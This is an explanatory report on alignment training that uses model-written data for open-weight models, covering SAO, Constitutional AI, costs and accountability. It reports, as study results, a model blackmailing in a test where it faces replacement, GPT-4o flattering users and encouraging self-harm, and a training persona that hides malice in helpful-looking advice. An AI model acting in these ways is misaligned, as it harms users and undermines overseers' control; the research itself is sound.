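# Governing AI alignment training that needs no human input

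## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and where a model's values come from

A large language model is a program that produces text, and its developers shape its behavior mainly by training it on examples. For most of the technology's history, that training depended on people to write sample answers or choose between the model's answers. Since 2025, researchers have published methods in which a model writes its own practice questions, answers them and judges the answers, so no person labels the training data. Anyone with the skill and modest computing power can apply such a method to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

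### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers, and a large model has billions. The model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, an algorithm measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. A tendency such as declining to help with burglary is spread across the weights rather than written as a rule in the finished file, and people learn about it mostly by testing the model.

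Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage of training. The model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. The reason, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from safely doing what a user wants.

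Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset to change its behaviour. The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, and it may already have been through several rounds of fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Microsoft researchers described a cheaper route in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on, or adapter. If $W_0$ is one of the model's grids of weights, LoRA learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin grids, $B$ and $A$:

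$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Suppose $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, and training changes only those. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement to a third. On the models its inventors tested, it matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning. People who can't afford to build a large model can therefore still modify one. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) explains that a user can add $BA$ to the frozen weights after training, which produces an ordinary model file the same size as the original.

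Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give an example of such a change in *Constitutional AI*. They asked a model trained only to be helpful how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended a fictitious app. They then had the model criticise and rewrite its answer, and the new version described the act as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. Fine-tuning on many questions paired with rewritten answers like this one teaches a model to decline from the start. Fine-tuning on pairs in which the answer complies has the opposite effect.

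### Training values in with people

People who test models use "values" to mean a model's stable tendencies in what it refuses, recommends and prefers, whether or not it has inner experience. "Safeguard" is a narrower term for a trained behaviour, or a filter added around the model, that makes it decline harmful requests.

Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, set the pattern for training values into a model. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The team then trained the language model on a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model to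 score its answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the aim of this kind of training as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

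Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference copy saved before training. The first term, $r$, rewards responses that people would like. The second term penalises drift from the reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Later methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model and train directly on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. In both cases, human judgement enters through the preferences, and most changes since 2022 concern who or what supplies them.

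Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the results about as much, which is somewhat reassuring, but the team called that experiment preliminary. Human rankings are also noisy. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently compared 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on 60% of them, when chance alone would produce about 50% agreement.

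### From labels to written principles

Constitutional AI, from the company Anthropic, replaced one part of this human labour with roughly ten principles, which Bai and colleagues wrote in ordinary English. Text that tells a model what counts as good can be called written criteria, and a long version is a constitution. The first stage of training was the criticise-and-rewrite routine from the wifi example. In the second stage, the model produced two responses to a harmful prompt, and a model acting as judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices then trained the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

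People still labelled the data on helpfulness, and paid workers had written many of the harmful prompts. But the training used no human labels for which answers were harmful, and crowdworkers nonetheless preferred the resulting assistant to one trained with such labels.

That paper's most interesting argument for governance is that a ten-sentence constitution makes a model's objectives easier to understand than human labels do. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and Bai and colleagues pointed out that publishing them reveals little about a model's objectives, because nobody can take in their combined effect. They also conceded that automating supervision could obscure how decisions get made, and that they had picked their own principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". An outsider can read a short constitution to see what the developer asked for, but the model judging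 answers against it may not apply it as a human reader would. Song notes that model judges tend to favour longer answers, the answer they see first, and text from their own model family.

### The shrinking human share

Researchers removed the rest of the human contribution step by step. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates and had GPT-3 expand them into 52,445 instructions, though in a sample of 200 only 54% were valid in every respect. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) first trained a model on 3,200 human-written examples and a smaller set of evaluations checked against human rankings, then had it score its own answers on a written five-point scale. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removed the seed examples. It gave an open-weight Llama 3 model only the marker that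 opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible user's question. Repeating this produced four million instructions with answers, and a separate reward model supplied preferences where they were needed. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had the model in training generate the prompts, responses and preferences, an arrangement known as a self-synthetic pipeline. By 2026 papers had "zero data" in their titles. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model sets increasingly hard tasks, another solves them, and the judge is retrained as they go, while *G-Zero* (2026) uses no external judge.

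Training with "zero" human input can still carry human choices from earlier training into the new data, even if nobody adds any during the run. The judge in J-Zero begins as a reward model that other researchers had already trained. Magpie works because Llama 3 had learned what users' questions look like during its developer's alignment training, on more than ten million examples. Before most of these methods existed, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) warned in their survey, *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, that automated alignment "does not imply the complete absence of human involvement".

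Deliberate human input now tends to go into the instructions that a model starts from. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), published in October by a team at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, describes a pipeline that gave the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B a written specification of good behaviour, twelve subject domains and three kinds of threat to consider. Qwen did the rest, writing over 14,000 training prompts and the marking schemes, then grading its own answers. On a test in which an AI agent that handles email learns that it faces replacement, Qwen's average rate of unethical acts such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The team had adapted the specification partly from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its closed Claude models, so one company's document helped shape the values of another company's open model, in training run by a third party.

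One reason for the shift, as Cao and colleagues argue, is that models have become hard for ordinary annotators to judge. Money is the more immediate reason. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs about $1.30 in labour, while a machine-made example costs one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. They trained three small open-weight models on each kind of data at equal cost. Machine-made data brought most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never caught up on summarisation. The comparison measures how often another model rated the answers favourably, so it is good evidence about general quality but weak evidence about values. The pipeline was also not fully self-synthetic, because one model wrote the examples and a larger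 one judged them. Still, a price gap of around a hundredfold explains why people fine-tuning on a small budget would skip the annotators.

### What changes when the weights are public

Companies offer different degrees of access to their models. Some models are available only through an app or a programming interface, and a few developers let customers fine-tune through such an interface while the company keeps the weights. An open-weight release lets people download the weights. It is usually less than open source, because the developer withholds the training data and training code. Customers of a closed service and people who download an open model may both be able to fine-tune, but only the customers do so on someone else's computers, where the owner can monitor the fine-tuning.

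Releasing a model's weights has considerable benefits. Bengio and colleagues point to developers who adapt models to minority languages or medical note-taking, users who keep sensitive data on their own machines, and poorer regions that could not pay to train a model of their own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that wide access decentralises power, and that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. Research on self-made training data also benefits. Banerjee and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly because a company can change a closed model during an experiment and partly so that others could audit and repeat the work.

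The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot recall them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A download site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a patch or see what people do with the model, and any filter it ships with the weights is trivial to switch off. These limits matter more because open models are, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

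### Four parties and three questions

One company usually takes a closed model from pretraining to the finished product. With open weights, the work may be divided among four roles. The original developer trains and releases the starting model. A modifier fine-tunes or otherwise alters it. A host, such as the website Hugging Face, stores and distributes the versions, and a deployer uses one of them in a product or service. For SIGMA, Alibaba is the original developer of Qwen, and the team at Apple and Johns Hopkins is the modifier. If the team uploaded the result to Hugging Face and a bank built a customer helpline on it, the bank would be the deployer. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and a dozen modifiers in different countries may alter a model in turn.

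Alignment training that needs no human input raises the questions of who can change an open-weight model's values, now that a modifier may need neither annotators nor a dataset, and who is accountable for training data that nobody has read. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and Casper and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the long chain of modifiers. Model-generated training data makes accountability harder to assign because the modifier started the process and may have written the criteria, but the examples came from a model that somebody else trained.

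The third question is what people should write down. A provenance record states which model made the training data, from which prompts and criteria, and how the data was filtered. It would also have to cover lineage, the chain of models from which a model or its data descends. Llama 3 wrote every question and answer in Magpie's four million instructions, so a new model trained on them has Llama 3 in its lineage even if the two share no weights.

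## How a model can be trained on data it wrote and judged itself

Yin and colleagues call their self-synthetic pipeline Self-Alignment Optimization, or SAO. They posted the paper as a preprint in October 2025 and published it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. SAO is worth studying closely because the procedure is short and the team replaced its parts one at a time to find out which mattered.

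### From a persona to a preference pair

SAO starts from a persona, a one-line description of an imaginary person. One persona in the paper is a political analyst who specialises in El Salvador. A script inserts the persona into a fixed template, which the model uses to guess a prompt this person might give it. The model writes only one prompt per persona, which helps keep the prompts varied.

To take an invented example, suppose the persona is "a retired postman who keeps an allotment". The model might write this prompt: "The plot next to mine is overgrown and the weeds are spreading. Write a note I can leave for my neighbour."

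The same model then answers the prompt twice. It picks its words partly at random, so the two answers differ. Suppose one is a friendly note that offers to spend a Saturday weeding together. The other is shorter and firmer, cites the allotment society's rules and asks the neighbour to clear the plot within two weeks.

Next the model judges the two answers, using a second template that contains instructions to be impartial and to rank them on four criteria: relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. It has to reply in a fixed format, such as "1 > 2", so that a script can read the ranking. If the model ranks the friendly note first, the script stores the prompt and both answers as a preference pair, with the friendly note marked as better, and moves on to the next persona.

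None of the four criteria covers whether to be warm or firm with a neighbour. The friendly note may have won because it was more complete, or because the model's earlier training made it favour conciliatory answers. We can't tell which from the stored pair, because the judge gives a ranking without reasons. In Yuan and colleagues' *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge had to justify each score in up to 100 words, which leaves at least some explanation to inspect. One such verdict has little effect, but if the model favours conciliatory answers across thousands of pairs, training on them will probably strengthen that preference without anyone having chosen it.

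People would also be unlikely to notice by reading the data. The standard SAO run uses 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 answers, most of them 400 to 800 words long. At an average of 600 words, that is 72 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to read them.

### How the pairs change the model

The last step is to train the model on its own verdicts. Yin and colleagues did this with a method from *SimPO* (2024), short for simple preference optimisation. It first gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score:

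$$s(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

For a pair with winning answer $y_w$ and losing answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$, to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. In the first formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would produce answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The modifier chooses the other two values, $\beta$, which scales the difference between the answers, and $\gamma$, the margin by which the winner should lead. Yin and colleagues used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$.

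Say the friendly note has 160 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.80 per token, while the firm note has 100 tokens and an average of −0.90. Multiplying these averages by $\beta$ gives scores of −8 and −9. The friendly note leads by 1, but the required margin is 3, so the number inside $\sigma$ is −2 and the loss for this pair is about 2.1. Training adjusts the weights to make the friendly note more probable relative to the firm one. When the gap between the averages reaches 0.3, the friendly note leads by the full margin and the loss has fallen to about 0.7. After that, training still pushes the gap wider, but more and more weakly.

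Dividing by length matters because long answers have low total probabilities. The friendly note's total log-probability is −128 and the firm note's is −90, so without the division the friendly note would look much less likely just because it is longer. SAO's answers tend to be long, so the team picked SimPO. On the same self-made pairs, Gemma, one of the two models the team trained, reached a 74% win rate on a test of chat quality with SimPO but only 50% with direct preference optimisation.

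SimPO also omits the reference copy of the starting model used in the standard formula for this kind of training. This saves memory, because a second model needn't stay loaded, but also removes the explicit penalty for drifting away from the starting model. To limit that drift, SAO instead relies on small adjustments and a single pass through the data.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) analyses the derivative of the SimPO loss and finds that it keeps pushing the model towards the answer labelled the winner until the margin is met, whether or not that answer is factually grounded. If the judge prefers a fluent answer that contains a mistake, training also makes the mistake more likely.

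### What the runs achieved

The team trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it (nine billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (eight billion). Training on 60,000 pairs took about 470 weight updates on four Nvidia A100 chips, a small job by the field's standards.

Their main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Because judge models tend to rate long answers higher, the test also gives a length-controlled win rate. Arena-Hard works similarly with 500 harder prompts, and in MT-Bench a judge model scores conversations out of ten. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

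| Test | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 51.1% | 69.2% | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 38.1% | 66.0% | 22.6% | 39.0% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 40.8% | 54.3% | 20.6% | 28.1% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.41 | 8.66 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard average | 74.28 | 74.41 | 68.19 | 68.20 |

Gemma improved greatly on AlpacaEval and ended up ahead of GPT-4o, which scored 57.5% with length control. This shows only that a judge model rated Gemma's answers to these prompts higher.

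The comparison with outside labels is more mixed. The team looked at versions of both models that other researchers had trained with SimPO on a public dataset called UltraFeedback. *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPT-4 supplied the preferences in this dataset. Gemma reached 72.4%, only slightly higher than with its own data, while Llama reached 53.7%, a gain of twenty points. Since the UltraFeedback labels also came from a model, we can't learn from either result how self-made preferences compare with human ones.

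SAO preserved Gemma's other abilities better than UltraFeedback training did. UltraFeedback training cut the model's leaderboard average from 74.28 to 70.38, mostly because its score on one common-sense test fell 15 points, while SAO left the average almost unchanged. Yin and colleagues suggest that outside data may not fit what a model can already do, whereas its own data does. That seems plausible insofar as a model's own answers are ones it was already likely to give.

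With another model, Qwen2-72B, as the judge on AlpacaEval, Gemma's raw win rate rose from 39% to 74% after training on 10,000 pairs, then stayed around 72% with more. The length-controlled rate kept climbing, from 70.3% at 10,000 pairs to 76.0% at 60,000. The team's conclusion that gains level off near 10,000 pairs is therefore true only of the raw rate.

In a second round, the trained Gemma wrote and judged a new set of data. The raw win rate rose again, from 74.1% to 86.5%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 70.3% to 74.1%, so much of the extra gain probably came from longer answers. Yuan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Llama 2 on its own verdicts. The average answer more than doubled in length between their first and third models.

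### The judge matters more than the writer

SAO uses one model as both writer and judge. To test the two roles separately, Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on four datasets, one for each combination of Gemma or Llama as writer and judge. When Gemma judged the answers, the trained model's raw win rate was 74.1% with Gemma's answers and 72.7% with Llama's. When Llama judged, the win rate was about 34% with either model's answers, lower than the 39.3% Gemma scored without extra training.

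They took this as evidence that the quality of the judging is critical. The judge clearly matters, but the difference is smaller in the length-controlled figures, which were 67% to 70% with Gemma as judge and 58% to 59% with Llama, compared with 56.5% before training. So with length controlled for, Llama's verdicts made Gemma slightly better, and the gap between the judges fell from about 40 points to between 8 and 12. A likely reason is that Gemma's verdicts favoured longer answers than Llama's did.

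A further experiment supports that reading. When the team replaced the judge with a rule that always picked the shorter answer, Gemma's raw win rate fell to 3.3%. Choosing winners at random gave 8.8%, so training on meaningless labels was far worse than not training at all.

The team also tested outside judges. Training on Gemma's own verdicts produced a raw win rate of 74.0%, against 68.5% for GPT-4o mini's, 52.8% for GPT-4o's and 41.4% for those of ArmoRM, an open reward model. It is surprising that a small model's own verdicts trained it better than GPT-4o's did. With length control, GPT-4o mini was slightly ahead of Gemma, at 71.5% to 70.3%, but GPT-4o still trailed at 63.4%. The winning answers picked by the three models were almost equally good on a separate ten-point quality scale, averaging 9.58 for Gemma's picks and 9.52 for GPT-4o's, so Gemma's advantage can't have much to do with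 picking better answers. Perhaps its verdicts follow patterns, including length, that are easy for Gemma to learn.

A modifier can do without an outside judge if the starting model is capable enough. When the team tried SAO on smaller models, Gemma-2-2B-it gained eight points with length control, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost nearly two. The team suspects that the weaker model couldn't judge well enough to be trained on its own judgments.

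The written criteria seemed to matter much less. Removing any one of the four lowered the raw win rate by at most 1.4 points, and removing accuracy lowered it by less than 0.1. This doesn't show that criteria have little influence on what a model learns, because the other three stayed in place each time, along with the general instruction to rank by quality. A model that has already learned to prefer accurate answers may keep preferring them without being told to. AlpacaEval may also be poor at detecting inaccuracy.

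Other evidence suggests that the judge's instructions can matter a great deal. Yuan and colleagues tested one model with two marking schemes. It agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the scheme added a point for each quality an answer had, but on only 26.6% when the scheme asked it to place answers in quality bands. In SIGMA, the pipeline from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, a written specification came with a large drop in unethical acts. Yin and colleagues never gave the judge criteria with a different aim, such as favoring bluntness or a political outlook, so their experiment does not show how far a modifier could steer a model by rewriting four lines of text.

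### What "no human input" leaves out

Yin and colleagues describe their data as entirely the model's own work, which is accurate for the prompts, answers and preferences, but people supplied much else.

The largest human contribution comes from the starting model. Google had already put Gemma-2-9B-it through alignment training, and Meta had done the same with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As with Magpie, human choices from that earlier training carry over into the new data.

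Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) show in *ALMA* how much prior alignment training matters for judging. They asked the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no alignment training, to score answers after seeing three examples. On RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, it got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning on 4,000 human ratings raised this to 67%, and letting it give fractional scores raised it to 85%. Since SAO depends so heavily on the judge, it would probably have failed with a base model. It relies on judgement that the model learned largely from the original developer's annotators.

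The personas are also a human contribution, though a diffuse one. They came from Persona Hub, a collection that other researchers had built automatically from text people had put on the web. When Yin and colleagues asked Gemma for prompts without giving it personas, 45.7% of the results were repeats. Four near-identical requests to summarise *Pride and Prejudice* with attention to Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy made up 744 of a set of 10,000 prompts. With personas, the repetition rate fell to 0.7%, and the win rate after training rose from 62.5% to 72.3%.

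The remaining repeats occurred because Gemma declined to write prompts for some of the personas. The safeguards Google had trained into Gemma therefore affected which subjects the new training data covered, although no one had decided they should.

Researchers also wrote the two templates, including the four criteria, which they adapted from earlier work. The templates total fewer than 200 words, so a provenance record could quote them in full. They are the only plain-language statement in the process of what the modifier wanted.

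Finally, people made the technical choices and decided when to stop. Swapping one training method for another changed the win rate by up to 24 points, more than any change to the criteria did. The team also set the amount of data and the number of rounds, and each extra round can strengthen the model's own preferences. Deciding when to stop requires some measure of progress from outside the loop. Yuan and colleagues had another company's model, Claude 2, compare successive versions of theirs. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) describes training only on synthetic data, with some conventional fine-tuning data set aside to check the results.

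SAO is therefore more accurately described as training without new human labels. It still uses a few short instructions and some technical settings from people, and it relies on the human work that went into the starting model. The modifier is responsible for the instructions and settings but may know very little about that earlier work.

### How SAO differs from its neighbours

Several other methods also train a model on synthetic data, and their names don't make clear who supplied what. In distillation, a stronger model teaches a weaker one, the student. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) describes one example, Lion, in which a proprietary model writes the instructions and reference answers, then judges the student's answers to find its weak points. The owner of the stronger model has some control because it can refuse to serve the modifier,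 whereas SAO runs entirely on the modifier's own machines.

Yuan and colleagues' model needed human-ranked examples before it judged its own answers, and a separate, already aligned model wrote the new prompts from human-written samples. ALMA relied less on such help. Yasunaga and colleagues gave a base model 5,000 example conversations and 4,000 ratings, then had it generate and select its own training data over ten rounds. The resulting model scored 22.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 22.9% for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. Even so, they concluded that good seed data was still essential and that "human input cannot be eliminated entirely".

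ICON² dispenses with the judge altogether. Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of opposite instructions, such as "You are an honest assistant" and "You are a dishonest assistant", and ran 1,024 ordinary requests through the model with each. Subtracting one set of internal activations from the other gave them a direction inside the model that corresponds roughly to honesty. They did the same for harmlessness and helpfulness, and for a longer, general description of a good assistant. When the model later wrote an answer, they added a little of the relevant direction to its activations:

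$$\hat{z} = z + \gamma_c\, u_c$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal state at a given layer, $u_c$ is the direction for criterion $c$, and $\gamma_c$ sets the strength of the push (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to SimPO's margin). A positive push produced the winning answer, and a negative push produced the losing one.

No person or model compares the two answers. The label depends only on the direction of the steering, so the worse answer can be labelled as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of steering could favour harmful but superficially plausible answers, and that the lack of human oversight raises concerns about fairness on culturally sensitive topics.

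| Method | Who supplies the prompts | Who supplies the responses | Who supplies the preferences | Who supplies the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (RLAIF) | Paid workers, for many of the harmful prompts | Model in training | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Researchers: about ten principles |
| Lion (distillation) | Stronger proprietary model | Stronger proprietary model | Stronger proprietary model, as referee | Researchers, in the templates |
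| Self-Rewarding | Separate aligned model, given human-written samples | Model in training | Model in training, taught with human rankings | Researchers: a five-point scale |
| Magpie | Aligned Llama 3, given an empty chat template | The same Llama 3 | Separate reward model, where needed | No written criteria |
| ICON² | Model in training, given an empty chat template | Model in training, with steering | No judge: the direction of steering decides | Researchers: opposite instructions |
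| ALMA | Base model, given 5,000 seed examples | Model in training and earlier versions of it | Model judge, taught with 4,000 human ratings | Researchers: a scale from 0 to 10 |
| SAO | Model in training, given web-derived personas | Model in training | Model in training | Researchers: four criteria |

SAO is the only method in which the model being trained supplies the prompts and responses and explicitly judges between the responses. But people wrote the criteria in every method that has written ones. The criteria are the cheapest part of the table to produce and the easiest for an outsider to read.

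### What the experiments did not measure

SAO's results concern chat quality and general ability. Yin and colleagues didn't test, in the paper or its appendix, whether Gemma or Llama still declined harmful requests after training, or whether their moral or political leanings had moved. The four criteria don't mention harm, so a judge that followed them literally could prefer a complete answer to a dangerous question over a refusal. But both models already had safeguards that may have influenced their verdicts, and ordinary personas rarely ask for anything dangerous. The training could therefore have weakened or strengthened the safeguards.

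TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's six components, comes closest to testing values. It checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Gemma's score rose by 2.6 points, but Llama's fell by 2.1. The team cautions in its impact statement that training a model only on data it generated itself may lead to inaccuracies.

A sample in the appendix shows how that might happen. Asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, the original Gemma named ten people and credited Meryl Streep with a Tony Award she never won. The trained version named 33 and organised them better, so a judge looking for completeness might well prefer its answer. But it lists Ingrid Bergman as a stage star who later moved into film, when she made her name in film, and it wrongly counts Judy Garland among performers with long Broadway careers. One sample can't establish a trend, and the original answer was wrong too,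 but the team chose this sample to illustrate the improvement.

The published version adds an analysis of the models' confidence. Yin and colleagues took 20 prompts from each of two tests and recorded the raw score, or logit, that the model gave to each token it chose. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the average rose from 32.9 to 35.6 after SAO, which they call consistent with greater confidence. This is weak evidence by itself, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analysis also does not show that the model became more accurate.

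Models did all the marking except on the leaderboard and a mathematics test, which have answer keys. The team repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with three other judges, two from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, and all three preferred the trained Gemma. They saw this as evidence of "genuine alignment improvements rather than judge-specific overfitting". The direction of the result looks solid, but the length-controlled gains were 4, 6 and 11 points, compared with 18 in the main result. Model judges may also share tastes that people don't have. Yuan and colleagues included a small human check, in which the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. Yin and colleagues report no human check.

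Both main models had fewer than ten billion parameters. Yin and colleagues expect larger models to gain more, which would make sense if larger models are better judges, but they lacked the resources to test this. Related studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Yasunaga and colleagues both left safety to future work. SIGMA measured changes in ethical behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters, but the people modifying it had set out to change that behaviour and had written a specification for it. For a run like SAO, where the criteria cover only the quality of the answers, the effect on a model's values is unknown.

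## Who gains the power to change a model's values

Fine-tuning can change a model's values by strengthening tendencies it already has, removing some of them, or installing new ones that the modifier has chosen. For example, if an open-weight model usually gives balanced answers about tax, a modifier could make it balanced more consistently, stop it from dodging the question of which policy is better, or make it argue for a flat tax whenever the subject comes up. People who worry about who controls a model usually have the installing of new tendencies in mind. This is also the hardest change to demonstrate, because a researcher has to show that the starting model lacked the preference and that the modified model expresses it in conversations unlike the training data.

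Training that needs no human input might seem to put this power in many more hands. The argument goes like this:

1. Changing a model's values used to require data that people had labelled.
2. Labels cost so much that most people couldn't attempt it.
3. Self-synthetic pipelines remove the need for labels.
4. Those pipelines can install values that the modifier chooses.

If this is true, far more people can now change the values of open-weight models. That conclusion is better supported than the argument for it. Human labels were already unnecessary years before SAO, and the best evidence that someone can give a model the values they choose comes from methods that start with a person's written description of the desired character.

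### Labels stopped being a barrier early

In 2022, Constitutional AI and Self-Instruct already used models to do much of the labelling and writing of training data. In 2023, several teams used OpenAI's GPT models to write training data, according to Yin and colleagues' review of earlier work. Removing a tendency takes even less work, since someone who only wants a model to stop refusing requests can largely do so with a small set of examples.

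Paying people to label SAO's 60,000 pairs would cost about $78,000, at the $1.30 per example that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. Making that many examples with a separate model as the judge would cost about $600, at one cent each. So nearly all of the saving comes from replacing people with any capable model. Having the model in training do everything itself would save at most another $600.

SAO lets a modifier avoid companies that sell access to strong models and can log the modifier's requests. But modifiers could already avoid them by using a second open-weight model as the teacher.

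### What a run costs now

SAO's computing bill is small enough to work out by hand. Assume 60,000 pairs and 800 tokens per answer, or roughly 600 words, which makes 96 million tokens of answers. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. For a model with nine billion parameters, training therefore takes

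$$6 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times (9.6 \times 10^{7}) \approx 5.2 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. The other steps add somewhat less than that again, if each prompt has about 200 tokens and the judge reads about 1,900 tokens per pair.

| Step | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompts | 12 million | 0.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Writing the answers | 96 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Judging the pairs | 114 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
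| Training | 96 million | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total | | 9.2 × 10¹⁸, or about 10¹⁹ |

A recent commercial project makes it possible to estimate the cost of the SAO run. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, built a family of models called Thomson on top of Alibaba's Qwen. The model card for *Thomson 1.0 Small* reports 1.63 × 10²³ operations in 35,207 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ per chip-hour. At that rate, one chip would finish the whole SAO run in a little over two hours. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger Thomson model's final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000. The project never used more than 368 of these chips. If all of them ran throughout, an hour on one chip cost about $2.40, and the SAO run would cost about five dollars.

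Most people would pay more, because a professional team keeps its chips busier than a novice would, and generating text token by token usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does. At a tenth of the efficiency, the run would cost about $50, and fifty attempts with different settings would cost roughly $2,600. The hourly price is also rough, because it would double if only half of the chips had been running.

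The cost of a training run also excludes most of the work of developing a model. Chen, Parker and colleagues estimate that developing Thomson cost about $40 million in total, nearly ninety times the price of the final run. Most of the money went to research, experiments and infrastructure that the company can reuse. A hobbyist copying a published recipe avoids much of that expense, but someone who wants a result that no recipe covers will need skilled people and a good way to test whether the change worked.

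### Installing a character from a written description

SAO's judge applied general criteria of quality, so training mostly reinforced preferences that Gemma already had. It doesn't show that someone could train a chosen set of values into a model for $5, or even $50. Character training goes further by starting from a constitution that describes who the model should be. AI companies had used it for some time without publishing the details.

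In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of character training. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for a humorous one. Most personas concern manner, but three are closer to values: one puts human flourishing first, one loves all living beings, and one hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

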